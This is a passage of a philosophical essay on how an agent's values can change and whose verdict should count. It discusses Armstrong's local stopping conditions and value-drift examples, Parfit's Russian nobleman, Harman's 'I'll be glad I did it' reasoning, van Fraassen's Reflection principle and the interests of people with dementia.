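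The article proposes that the actual self is free to choose which ideal self to give authority to, much as one might appoint a trustee. Deciding what to do then becomes partly deciding who to be. One advantage is that advice from an ideal self Greenie has chosen has a good chance of moving her, and subjectivists generally want reasons to be able to move the agent. The article rejects giving priority to the ideal self closest to the actual one. The reason for idealising was that the actual self is often mistaken, so an ideal self should not gain priority by sharing her mistakes. Several ideal selves might also be equally close.

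This approach has the weakness of handing the decision back to the person whose judgement was in doubt. Every candidate on her list is already well informed and consistent, which limits the risk, because she can't pick one that rests on a factual error. But she can still pick the terrorist, and she can choose sensibly only among selves she can understand, which rules out anything like the galaxy-sized brain.

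Another reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that a person could avoid that last difficulty by taking small steps instead of choosing a distant ideal self. She starts with a version of herself who is merely rested, safe and under no pressure. That self can probably judge the next improvement better than the tired and frightened original could, and the process continues with each self approving the next. The reader acknowledged that once the early steps have fixed the obvious problems, the choice between ways of continuing becomes hard again. Even the early steps involve value judgements, since rest and safety may strengthen some of a person's motives at the expense of others.

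Small risks of error can also add up. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping what the original self would care about on reflection, the chance of keeping it through 20 steps is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. A defender can answer that the selves become better judges with each step. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves every step, the chance of keeping it never falls below about 90 per cent, however long the chain. So the proposal depends on whether the selves do improve at judging the next step. They would find this hard to check themselves, because a self that had already gone wrong could be just as confident about its next step as one that had not.

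## How can an agent become stuck with values it would have rejected?

A series of selves, each approving the next, has to end somewhere, most naturally when the latest self sees nothing left to change. Armstrong, who wanted a limit on how far his own values could drift, distrusts this stopping point because an agent can stop wanting to change for reasons that have nothing to do with having good values.

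Armstrong made the argument in *Values determined by “stopping” properties* (2018). A process of revising values ends when its stopping condition is met. Armstrong calls a stopping condition local if it depends only on how things are at the end. "The agent no longer wants to revise anything" is local because whether it holds does not depend on the agent's original values or how they changed.

It is easy to miss that the final check doesn't use the starting values, because those values do go into the process. In an earlier post, *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong describes how someone might try to make her moral views consistent. She starts with her intuitions, moves back and forth between principles and cases, and resolves conflicts as she finds them. She stops when she no longer wants to change her views or her rules for changing them. She hopes that decent intuitions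 will lead to a decent result, but at the end she checks only whether her final views satisfy her by their own standards, a check that someone with Hutcheson's malicious moral sense would also pass.

### Lotus-eaters and mindless outsourcers

In the *Odyssey*, sailors who eat the lotus lose all interest in going home, and Odysseus has to drag them weeping back to the ships. Armstrong's lotus-eaters are people who have followed hedonism to its logical conclusion and live in drowsy contentment. They don't want to wake from it, and would decline other values if someone offered them. A man who cared about his children and his work at thirty might be horrified to learn that he would end up like this. Once he had, he would be stuck, because he would approve of his new values even though his earlier self would have rejected them on reflection.

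The "mindless outsourcers" start from a wish to be efficient. Armstrong imagines competing uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload might hand its bookkeeping to a specialised program because the program is faster, then its planning, then even its leisure activities. Uploads that keep the parts of themselves that make them less efficient lose business to those that don't. Eventually the uploads have given up everything that made them people, and the process stops because no one is left who could want anything different.

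The outsourcing uploads are weaker evidence against reflective endorsement than the lotus-eaters, because an upload may hate every step and take it anyway to stay in business, without ever approving of what it is becoming. Its final condition also isn't strictly a trap, since nobody is left to approve of it.

### A million small gains

Armstrong uses a game to show how far a weak pressure can move a process that stops when a local condition is met. Two players each name a number between 0 and 1,000,000. Both start at 1,000,000 and take turns adjusting their numbers until neither wants to change. The player with the highest number gets that much in euros, and the player with the strictly lowest number gets "that much plus two".

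Those payoffs don't quite produce the result he describes. If each player's own number sets the payment, the first player gains a euro by dropping to 999,999, which brings in 1,000,001. But the second player then gets 1,000,000 whether she stays put or drops to 999,998, so she has no reason to move. The game works if both players receive the lower of the two numbers and whoever named it gets two euros extra, which is a version of the traveller's dilemma. The second player then gets 999,999 by staying and 1,000,000 by dropping to 999,998. She drops, and the first player faces the same choice two euros further down.

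If each player considers only their own payoff from the next move, they keep moving until one is at 1 and the other at 0. Under the repaired rules this takes a million moves, and each move earns the player who makes it one euro more than staying put. The players could have shared two million euros at the start, but they finish with two euros between them. Neither can now do better by moving alone, so this meets the stopping condition. They would have lost more if they had started higher, and Armstrong concludes that a local stopping condition puts no limit on how bad the result can be.

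The game does establish that, but the losses come from two players undercutting each other. One person who controlled both numbers would leave them at a million. So the example is a good model of competing uploads but a rather poor one of a person reflecting alone.

### Mahatma Armstrong

The one-person case is a story about himself that Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, told as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for a very powerful AI. Armstrong imagines that he can rewrite his own motives and does so in stages:

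1. Armstrong as he is now wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. The second Armstrong makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals.
3. The third can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he extends equal concern to every sentient creature.
4. The fourth is bothered that nobody can define sentience clearly. He extends his concern to all living things.
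5. The fifth notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
6. The sixth reflects that there may be beauty in anything for the right beholder, and values everything.
7. The seventh is distressed to see animals eating one another and damaging valuable rocks. He resolves to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

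Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He doesn't think the seventh self's values are any better for having developed from his own, since torture could also get him to accept almost any values.

Several readers objected to the reasoning behind the steps in Armstrong's example. A boundary can be vague and still matter, so someone who can't say exactly which animals are sentient can still care more about a dog than a nettle. Deciding to value everything worthwhile is circular, and an agent that is supposedly becoming more intelligent should notice this. Someone who values both rocks and animals can also weigh them against each other without eliminating the animals. Armstrong answered that the example was only an illustration, and that anyone who found it unconvincing should substitute their own example of value drift. That answer is a little too easy, because the interesting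 claim is that a series of sound steps can end somewhere terrible, and at least two of his steps are unsound.

Yudkowsky replied that he would show the AI this sequence as an example of how extrapolation should not go. He then imagined the AI asking which transition was the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibited it. Another reader continued the dialogue by having the human admit that he isn't clever enough to answer and ask the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks him for a rule for telling which ways of doing that are safe.

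Readers disagreed about which step was forbidden. One chose the first, because someone who didn't know what they were doing would be unlikely to get the early steps right. Another chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them.

### Approved steps to a rejected place

An agent may reach values it would have rejected through a series of small changes, each of which it approves. Suppose, for illustration, that values lie along a line and a woman starts at 0. She approves of any move of one unit, because a self that close is much like her, but on reflection she would reject any self more than three units away. Each later self has the same attitudes, measured from its own position. Ten approved moves in one direction take her to 10, seven units beyond the furthest point she would have accepted at the start. No self made a mistake by its own standards. Even the move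 from 3 to 4, which crossed the original limit, seemed ordinary to the self at 3. The self at 10 doesn't want to go back, because the original values are now seven units beyond its own limit.

The direction of the moves matters as well as their number. If each move went one way or the other at random, ten moves would leave her outside her original limit about a third of the time, and a hundred moves about three quarters of the time. Mahatma Armstrong's values drift faster because nearly every version of him pushes the same way, towards wider concern.

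In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, Armstrong distinguishes two ways of responding to such a chain. Someone who reasons differentially accepts the destination because each step is acceptable, while someone who reasons integrally finds the destination unacceptable and concludes that some step must be rejected, even if nothing is wrong with that step in itself. He took the distinction from population ethics, where trillions of small steps, such as adding happy people or sharing happiness more equally, lead to the conclusion that creating trillions of people in unremitting agony can improve the world, provided one also creates enough happy people. Armstrong rejects this conclusion and accepts that the point where he stops the argument will be somewhat arbitrary, like a rule about how many grains make a heap.

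A reader called this motivated reasoning. The reader argued that if the steps seem right and their sum seems wrong, there is an error somewhere. People are notoriously bad at adding up small amounts, so in the reader's view they should look for the error before they reject anything. Armstrong answered that two sets of values conflict, so the person has to choose which parts of them to give up. Both have a point. A woman who agrees to a hundred small favours may have failed to add them up, but adding up won't help someone who knows where the steps lead and still finds each of them acceptable.

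A puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn supports Armstrong here. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. Each week he can turn it up one notch, too little for him to feel, in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each increase seems well worth accepting for the money. After enough weeks he is in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to zero. His values never changed, yet he approved of every step and rejects the result. The same can certainly happen to someone whose values change with every step.

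Foresight helps somewhat. Armstrong says that now that he knows where his altruism could lead, he must change the path, perhaps by wanting less altruism or by leaving his motives alone. The woman at 0 could likewise decide to stop at 3. But she would have to keep that resolution once she reached 3, when she would see nothing wrong with 4. People also tend not to foresee which values they will lose, if the students whom Molouki and colleagues followed are typical.

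### Losing a value on the way

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong observes that very simple values readily become consistent, and so do flat ones, which rank nothing above anything else. Someone who cares about only one thing, for example, has no conflicts to resolve. Human values are messy, and he sees no reason why making them consistent should produce anything simple unless the process discards many of them.

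When an agent revises its values until they fit together, mistakes tend to end the process early. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives the example of someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to let individuals be free. These values are hard to balance when, for instance, a culture depends on arranged marriages. If she drops one of them, perhaps because she is charmed by a vision of some future society, her remaining views fit together much better. This brings her closer to stopping, whereas a mistake that added a conflict would have kept her working. Nothing she still cares about gives her a reason to bring the lost value back.

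One reader thought that an agent whose values had changed would notice that her new morality was inconsistent with the old one, and could then repair the damage. She could if she compared the two, but a local stopping condition doesn't require her to. The same reader pointed out that most Westerners no longer value honouring their ancestors, although doing so fits well enough with the rest of what they care about. Honouring them took resources, and the ancestors couldn't enforce it.

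However, an agent's values can become simpler without losing anything valuable. Another reader noted that a man who believes he has different duties to his own race than to everyone else will have simpler and more consistent views if he comes to treat everybody alike.

### Sour grapes

People can lose values in much the same way without trying to improve themselves. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In the 1980s the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, in which people come to want only what they can get. He was arguing against the view that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't reach them.

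The adjustment stops when a person no longer wants anything out of reach. This is again a local condition, and she can meet it by getting more or by wanting less.

The fox has a false belief about the grapes that tasting a ripe one would correct, so he is not trapped. If he had instead lost his taste for grapes, he would have made no mistake. Whether he was trapped would then depend on what he would have thought of that change, on reflection, when he still wanted them.

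Many changes in values are ordinary adjustments to circumstances. A runner who ruins her knee may come to care about coaching instead, and on the day of the accident she would probably have hoped for that. Stoics and Buddhists go further and deliberately try to want what they can have. Elster called this character planning and distinguished it from sour grapes. A girl who longs to study but whose family forbids it may change differently. By forty, she thinks learning is unsuitable for women, keeps her own daughters at home, and would refuse a place at a school. She is stuck with these views if, as a girl, she would have rejected them even after thinking them over.

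One of Elster's critics proposed using people's own appraisal of their adaptive preferences to separate the good ones from the bad. This test works for the runner but fails for the woman of forty, who appraises her preferences favourably because she is trapped.

A harder case is a woman who grew up where no girl had ever studied and who never wanted to study. No earlier self of hers would reject her values, so they don't count as a trap. Most people would say that something has gone wrong for her too, but justifying this requires appealing to an idealised self or to some standard outside her.

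### Distant values and bad ones

Readers of *Values determined by “stopping” properties* questioned whether distance from the original values is the problem. One cared a great deal about reducing intense suffering. He also valued literature, sex and democracy, but he wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced these with something he couldn't comprehend, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. He pictured his values as a point with a hundred coordinates, only ten of which were important to him, so the other ninety could move any distance without the result being bad.

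Armstrong asked the reader in what sense he held those other values at all. The reader explained that he wanted such things in his own life, not necessarily in other people's. Armstrong replied that, in that case, descendants who lack them haven't moved far from the reader's values. He suggested measuring distance by how much an agent loses, by its present values, when an agent with other values takes over. This is in effect the loss *V(a)* − *V(b)* from the argument for freezing. By that measure, distant values are bad by definition. This answers the reader, but it also means the warning about distance adds nothing to the warning about bad outcomes.

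A different reader argued that stability isn't what makes lotus-eating bad, because a future that alternated between lotus-eating and mindless outsourcing would never settle, yet would be about as bad as either. This seems right, though stability does make a bad outcome last. The alternating future would last too, since it would keep returning to two conditions that its founders would have rejected and never get back to one that they would accept.

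The reader then raised moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Armstrong had said he disliked some versions of it because whatever counts as discovering the moral facts becomes one more local stopping condition. The reader objected that many people would like to reach the moral truth even if it is far from what they now believe. Armstrong answered that if the destination is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, "maybe with some oddities". He thought a realist should either demonstrate this or let him add some tie to present values, since the tie should make little difference if the realist is right. Some realists expect the truth to horrify us, and he wasn't willing to pursue it on those terms.

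His answer relies heavily on people's present judgement. One reader of Armstrong's story imagined an eighteenth-century white man who refuses rights to black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. This man is reasoning integrally but is still wrong. Another reader imagined children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve "the problem of growing up". Armstrong replied that his colleagues had discussed whether it would be right to create beings with adult intelligence and children's preferences.

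In the interview for the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that the starting person can't have a veto over the outcome, because some of her preferences rest on false beliefs. This reasoning applies to the eighteenth-century man insofar as his prejudice rests on mistakes about women, but not to the children, who may have no false beliefs and may correctly foresee how dull they will become.

### Why most people don't drift into cruelty

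An attractor is a state that a process tends to move towards and stay in once it arrives. Armstrong suggested counting the attractors in a process of extrapolating values. He thought that if ten trillion starting moralities led to a thousand end points, moral realism would certainly be wrong and the process would clearly be flawed. A reader asked why this would follow. There may be far fewer satisfactory moralities than possible ones, just as most problems have fewer solutions than guesses. The count alone can't show whether the process has found good moralities or thrown away what people put into it, so someone would have to examine the end points themselves.

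In another forum exchange, a critic suggested to Armstrong that a machine with constant values might be bad, since people's own values aren't constant. Armstrong answered that there are many bad attractors, or stable outcomes, and that an agent whose values keep changing will eventually fall into one. Anyone who wants values to change only in sensible ways must therefore rule those outcomes out, which means asking for a "zone of stability" instead of a single fixed point.

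The critic asked why, in that case, normal people don't turn into sociopaths as they get older. Armstrong gave two reasons. The first is that people respond to social pressure because they lack the power to ignore it, and their instincts suit life in a tribe, where deviant behaviour put people at a disadvantage. The second is that evolution tends to produce robust creatures, even if they are inefficient. A superintelligent machine or human could ignore the social pressure. Armstrong would start to worry about ordinary people too if they became able to modify themselves freely.

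A simpler reason is that people don't live very long. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of falling into a trap. She has about a 93 per cent chance of avoiding it for 70 years, but less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it for 5,000. Ordinary lives therefore tell us little about what would happen to an agent that lasted much longer. Armstrong's "eventually" isn't guaranteed even for such an agent, because its yearly risk might keep shrinking, as it could for a chain of selves that judge better at each step.

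Social pressure also offers less protection than his answer suggests. It keeps people's values close to those of the people around them, which helps when those people are decent. But the heir to a slave plantation was under social pressure too, and most of it would have come from other slave-owners.

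## When earlier and later selves disagree, whose verdict counts?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". Years later, after his ideals have faded, he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses.

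The middle-aged landowner may have thought hard about socialism and still be glad he gave it up. He is in a trap, as the term is defined, because the young man considered becoming like him and rejected it. But that definition gives priority to the young man's judgment, and the landowner could fairly ask why.

### The case for the earlier self

When the Russian signs the document, only his young self is there to decide, and he must use his own values. He also has some reason to call the later change in his values a corruption. A man who inherits large estates has a strong motive to believe that landowners deserve their land. If his socialism fades just as he inherits, his new wealth explains this at least as well as any argument he has come across.

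Parfit (1973) offers a further defence of the wife. He distinguishes connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from continuity, meaning a chain of such links. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of a day when she was ten, but she is still continuous with the girl she was then if, on every day since, she remembered the day before. Connectedness comes in degrees, and when it is weak, Parfit thinks we can speak of an earlier and a later self almost as if they were two people. On this view, the wife made her promise to the earlier self, who is gone, and only he could have released her from it.

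In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) points out that the same view implies that one self can't bind another by a promise, yet the young man is giving away land that his later self will inherit. Parfit would have to explain why the young man can bind his later self if that later self can't release the wife from her promise. Beck also notes that the wife will have changed over twenty years. If she is a new self too, the promise no longer binds her. If her husband's change of ideals amounts to his death, she is his widow and can't give the consent that the document requires from his wife. Beck's serious point is that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. If her obligation partly survives the years, his right to release her from it partly survives too.

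Dividing the Russian into selves doesn't help the young man much. If the younger and older selves are separate people, the land isn't the young man's to give, and if they are one person, the older man can release his wife from her promise. Korsgaard objects that the young man doesn't treat his future reasons as reasons, and sets out to make sure that his younger self wins.

Much of the sympathy for the wife's refusal may come from sympathy for the peasants. Suppose a young aristocrat believes in serfdom and worries that he will go soft. He signs a document that stops him from freeing his serfs and makes his wife promise to hold him to it. At fifty he finds serfdom appalling, but she is loyal to the man she married and refuses to release him. As in the Russian case, only the younger self was there to decide, and the wife's promise is just as solemn. The only difference is the charge of corruption,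 and making that charge requires a view about which values are worse or about what caused the change.

### The case for the later self

The later self has to live with the result and may also know more. By fifty, for example, the Russian might have seen what became of estates that other idealists gave away.

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, starts from the fact that an earlier self can restrict a later one, which can't defend itself. Because this power comes only from the direction of time, she thinks the earlier self isn't entitled to use it as it likes. Joel Feinberg had argued that children have a right to an open future, and Viganò gives later selves a similar right to an "open present". The earlier self may pursue its own principles, but it should protect the things, such as health, education and an income, that a later self would need to pursue any other principles.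 For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get a general education. If her core principles change, she may abandon the earlier plan.

This protects the landowner less than he might hope. Hardly any way of life requires vast estates, so the young man could give most of them away if he kept enough to live on. The promise is harder to defend, since its purpose is to stop the later self from abandoning the plan. But Viganò's theory concerns what people owe themselves, and the peasants might reasonably say that what happens to the land concerns them too.

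People rarely think that they must obey their past desires. Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who resolves to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday but no longer wants to when the day comes. Parfit badly wanted to be a poet when he was young, but he doubted that this gave him any reason to write poems once the desire had gone. Franklin-Hall (2024) discusses both examples in *Remaining True to Ourselves* and adds that values differ from mere desires because they involve judgements. Someone whose values have changed must think that her new ones are better justified, so the old ones look to her like beliefs she has discarded.

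The earlier self thinks the same about the later one's values. Franklin-Hall considers the reply that later selves have had more time to gather evidence, but finds it too weak because it fails whenever a person's judgement has got worse. He argues instead that people make up their minds over time, starting from what they previously thought. An observer who weighs a woman's old values against her new ones, as if she held both, ignores that she has made up her mind.

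That is a good reason for other people to defer to a competent adult about her own good. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to become a person who will think differently, because she hasn't yet changed her mind. Parfit thought that the reasons people will have later carry some authority now, and that subjectivists couldn't account for this. Shemmer says in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that subjectivists have divided over whether only present desires are a fundamental source of reasons. Everyday prudence doesn't settle the matter, because a young man who saves for old age is providing for someone with different tastes and doesn't need to adopt them now.

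### "I'll be glad I did it"

A person facing a change of values may try to imagine how her later self will judge it. If she can tell that she will be glad she changed, it seems she should go ahead. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad the next day if she works, and concludes that she should work, which looks like excellent reasoning.

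But a girl of fourteen can reason in the same way about having a baby. She knows she would love the child and never wish she had waited. Conceiving now would still be a mistake, because her education would suffer and she isn't ready to be a good mother. Her later gladness wouldn't rest on false beliefs, and Harman thinks it would be entirely reasonable. By contrast, if a drug made someone glad about terrible decisions, that gladness would be unreasonable.

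Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it later, when she will be no worse at knowing or evaluating things. Harman argues that this is false because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. Because the mother loves her daughter, she can admit that waiting would have been better and still prefer the world with her daughter in it. At fourteen, she lacks that reason because she has no daughter to love.

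Harman's more controversial example is a couple deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him follow speech. If they decline, they will come to love an adult whose character has been deeply shaped by his deafness, and neither they nor he will wish he had been someone else. Harman thinks they should choose the implant because she believes deafness closes off more than it offers. Many deaf people reject that premise, but her criticism of the inference doesn't depend on it, since the family would be glad whether or not the implant would have been better for the child.

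Working on the paper is the better choice, which is why Harman should do it and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is therefore evidence that she should work. The girl would be glad because she had the child, whether or not having it was wise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a choice is as likely to be good as bad. If people are later glad in 90 per cent of good cases and 30 per cent of bad ones, learning that they will be glad raises the probability that the choice is good from 50 to 75 per cent. If they are glad in 90 per cent of both, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

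The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had in her twenties, so the same reasoning would support both conceiving now and waiting. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would make the whole family worse off, but once it was born, Mary would find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she stopped at four, her satisfaction at having chosen sensibly would be much milder.

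Harman's example of the Army Reserves is closer to an ordinary change of values. A man who doesn't mind being lazy and enjoys challenging authority considers joining in peacetime. Service would make him tougher and more respectful, and he would come to value those traits. Harman does not accept his later approval as a reason to join, though many people would. He would be glad partly because he could no longer identify with the man he would otherwise have been, which is one of the warning signs she lists.

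A case that Harman borrows from Parfit suggests that the principle can fail even where neither love nor a new character is involved. On Thursday, a patient would rather have a painful operation on Sunday than a more painful one on Saturday. On Sunday she wakes with no memory of the day before, and hopes that she has already had the worse one. Her preference has reversed because the pain would now be over. Even if the new preference is reasonable on Sunday, that doesn't make it reasonable on Thursday.

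Harman's examples do not refute a more demanding test, under which a person should do something if she would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. A selfish man meets this test for becoming kinder if he would be glad to have changed and would otherwise wish in old age that he had. The man considering the Reserves probably does not meet it for joining, since he would be quite content as a civilian. Harman leaves open whether the test is sound, because some experiences might make it reasonable to regret even the right choice, though she found no clear example. The test also gives no guidance when both possible later selves would be content.

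Other people's gladness raises the same problem. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about the value of the experience. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they notice how glad they are that their children exist and don't realise that this gladness would be reasonable even if having children had not been the better choice. The woman might learn more by asking parents what their days are like than by asking whether they would do it again.

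### Is there learning for values?

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for belief that resembles the one Harman rejects for desire. Let *P*₀ be a person's probabilities now and *P*₁ her probabilities at some later time. His Reflection principle is:

*P*₀(*A* | *P*₁(*A*) = *n*) = *n*

An agent should give *A* a probability of *n* now, on the supposition that she will later give it *n*. Her present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might later have, weighted by how likely each is. If tomorrow's test results are equally likely to take her to 80 per cent or to 20 per cent, she should be at 50 per cent today.

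Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a looser version: a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. He imagines a weather forecaster who, at six in the evening, announces a 50 per cent chance of rain. Under the forecaster's own procedures, the figure will be below 20 per cent by eight the next morning, whatever data arrive overnight. The forecaster can therefore know that something is wrong with the evening forecast before the data arrive.

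The rule of deferring to one's future beliefs fails when those beliefs won't come from learning. *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen 1991) gives the example of a drug that will make a person confident that she can fly. Expecting to take the drug shouldn't make her any more confident of this now. Maher (1992) similarly argues that people are right to discount in advance the opinions they will form while drunk. A more defensible rule would have people defer to a future belief only insofar as they expect to reach it by learning.

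Van Fraassen also applied his reasoning to values, using the example of a boy called Pierino. Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block now and buys them back a year later for nine blocks. Each trade seems fair to him when he makes it, but he ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. To rule out such losses, his present valuation must lie within the range of valuations he may have later. Van Fraassen had by then stopped relying on such arguments because he thought they might depend on an oversimplified model of decisions.

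Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that Pierino should care about marbles now. He has a reason to keep them because he will want them next year, much as his mother might have a reason to keep them for him. This makes the marbles more useful to him without making him enjoy them more for their own sake.

Harman explains that belief and desire might differ because beliefs always aim at the truth. The truth about a given matter doesn't change, so a better-informed later self is an authority on the question the earlier self was asking. Reasonable preferences have no such fixed target. Franklin-Hall thinks values do involve judgements that can be right or wrong, and he gives a rule much like van Fraassen's. A person should try to value now what she expects to value later if she expects to be better placed then to judge what is worthwhile, and should disregard the later verdict if she expects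 her judgement to be worse.

This rule fits some changes well. Suppose a student is confident that two years of careful reading will convince her that fish suffering matters a great deal. If she trusts the reading, she has good reason to give their suffering more weight today. She would have no such reason if she expected the same change because her housemates would tease her until she gave in. The case of the work-minded woman who has a daughter is different. She can be sure before the birth that she will love the child, but she isn't overlooking anything if she doesn't love her yet.

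The hard part is explaining why the reading counts as learning. In the case of the drug, whether people can fly doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A moral realist can say something similar about fish. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts has to rely on her present view of what counts as a good reason, which is one of her meta-values. So for her, the analogy with learning gives the later self authority only by the earlier self's standards.

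### When the later self cannot explain the change

Franklin-Hall describes Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly contentedly in a care home. He walks around the common areas half-dressed and has hardly any privacy. This doesn't bother him, but it upsets his children, who remember that he used to think privacy and propriety essential to living with dignity. Ms Bell, who also has dementia, happily gives her neighbours the heirlooms she once cared much about keeping in the family. Franklin-Hall asks what is good for these two people, leaving aside what their relatives want.

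The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good, such as achievement, friendship and living up to an ideal. He thought that nothing can make a life better in this second sense unless the person endorses its value at some level. But he also held that someone who has lost any sense of his life as a whole no longer has a view about what would make it good, so other people should go by the view he used to have. On this account, Mr Amato's present attitude would not override his earlier view, and his children would be right to think that his dignity still matters for his sake.

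Rebecca Dresser defends the present patient's interests. She argues that people's interests depend on their capacities, and that it is "nonsense" to claim that privacy and dignity affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. She also points out that people may badly misjudge beforehand what living with dementia will be like.

Her opponents reply that people can suffer harms they never notice. Thomas Nagel's example is a man whose friends are kind to his face and ridicule him behind his back. A defender of Dresser can accept this, because the man would mind if he found out, while Mr Amato knows he is half-dressed and doesn't mind. Jennifer Hawkins holds a view of this kind, on which something can directly benefit or harm a person at a given time only if that person responds to it at that time, or would if they knew about it.

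Franklin-Hall challenges Hawkins with the imagined case of Jay, who abandoned his family twenty-five years ago and now wants his daughter's forgiveness more than anything. She leaves a message forgiving him, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Hawkins's rule implies that the forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because the annoyance came from the illness and not from Jay's real outlook. He calls it a short step from Jay's case to the values a person had before dementia. The step seems longer than that, because Jay would have welcomed the message if he had got better, so in a sense he still had his old outlook, whereas Mr Amato's concern for privacy is unlikely to return.

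Agnieszka Jaworska objects that Dworkin expects too much of patients. A person can value something without a theory of her whole life if she thinks it would be a mistake to stop valuing it and can say something about why. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can do this. Jaworska later lowered the requirement to caring, a lasting emotional concern for something. On this view, only a patient's present outlook counts while she can still care. Ms Bell cares about making people happy, so her old wishes about the heirlooms have no bearing on her interests.

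Franklin-Hall replies by imagining that Ms Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at 85 and about anything at all at 88. On Jaworska's view, keeping them in the family is no good to her at 85 but becomes good for her again at 88. It is hard to believe that an interest could disappear and return like that. He also asks why a woman's lifelong commitment to giving a tenth of her income to her church should stop counting merely because she still cares about something unrelated. Jaworska's defenders could say that anyone who still has a point of view is entitled to live by it, but this wouldn't explain why the old commitment must count for nothing when honouring it doesn't take away anything she now cares about.

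Franklin-Hall himself proposes taking each value separately and asking whether the person is answerable for having lost it. She is answerable if she can still understand what she used to value and why, so that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. Her present view then replaces the old one. If she can't understand it, she never revised that value, and it still bears on her interests, alongside her current values. He quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient did not change her mind but "the disease changed her mind".

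Jaworska describes Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who found it unthinkable to refuse lifesaving treatment. His faith faded as Alzheimer's disease weakened his reasoning, and after his wife's death he said he was ready to die. Franklin-Hall would still give Mr O'Connor's old convictions some weight if he can no longer grasp them, but they would not necessarily settle the matter. Franklin-Hall contrasts him with Don, who meant to stay a bachelor but is now delighted to be a husband and father. Don finds his former outlook alien, but he can still explain what appealed to him about a life without family duties. Franklin-Hall admits that the difference between the two cases is one of degree.

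When a patient's old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining her as she was just before the illness and asking what she would want if she could observe her present life, sympathised with her present concerns and knew that she was about to take the present patient's place. He concedes that this idealised self may give some priority to the earlier perspective, but he says that only someone without the impairment could consider both.

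Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, writes that she finds meaning and identity in the present, not in past events. People in her position may not want their relatives to act on behalf of the person they used to be. Franklin-Hall answers that an old value can matter to a patient's interests even if no one is justified in enforcing it. Insisting that Mr Amato wear a shirt, for example, could do more harm by frightening him than good by protecting his dignity. With that limit, Franklin-Hall's account is the most convincing of the four because it lets relatives consider both who the patient was and who he is now.

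### Two rules and four cases

We can use answerability to judge whether someone has revised a value, but not whether she was right to. The middle-aged Russian is answerable for losing his socialism even if he let it fade, because he can still understand it. A student might join a cult and within a year value obedience to its leader above her friends and her degree. She is probably answerable too, since she remembers her old values and will explain at length why she thinks they were shallow. Franklin-Hall sets manipulation aside, so he doesn't say whether her new values have the usual authority.

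The table applies two rules to these cases. One accepts a change only if the earlier self endorses it, and the other only if the later self does. The new parent is the woman who put her work first, and we assume she did not want the change beforehand. Each rule then gives the same result for her as for the convert.

| Case | Prospective endorsement only | Retrospective endorsement only |
|---|---|---|
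| The Russian | Rejects the loss of his ideals. It would equally reject the young aristocrat's turn against serfdom. | Accepts the loss if the landowner has examined it and approves. It would also have accepted his remaining a socialist. |
| New parent | Rejects her new priorities, even if they would make her life better. | Accepts them, though her love for the child would make her glad in any case. |
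| Cult convert | Rejects her new obedience. | Accepts it if her approval survives her own scrutiny, which the cult may have shaped. |
| Dementia patient | Rejects the loss of his concern for privacy. | Cannot accept the loss if he is no longer able to examine it. His contentment isn't endorsement. |

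## Can the verdicts of all an agent's selves be combined into one rule?

Letting only the earlier self or only the later self decide gives poor results in some cases. The obvious remedy is to combine their verdicts, either by averaging them or by acting only where they agree.

### The average self

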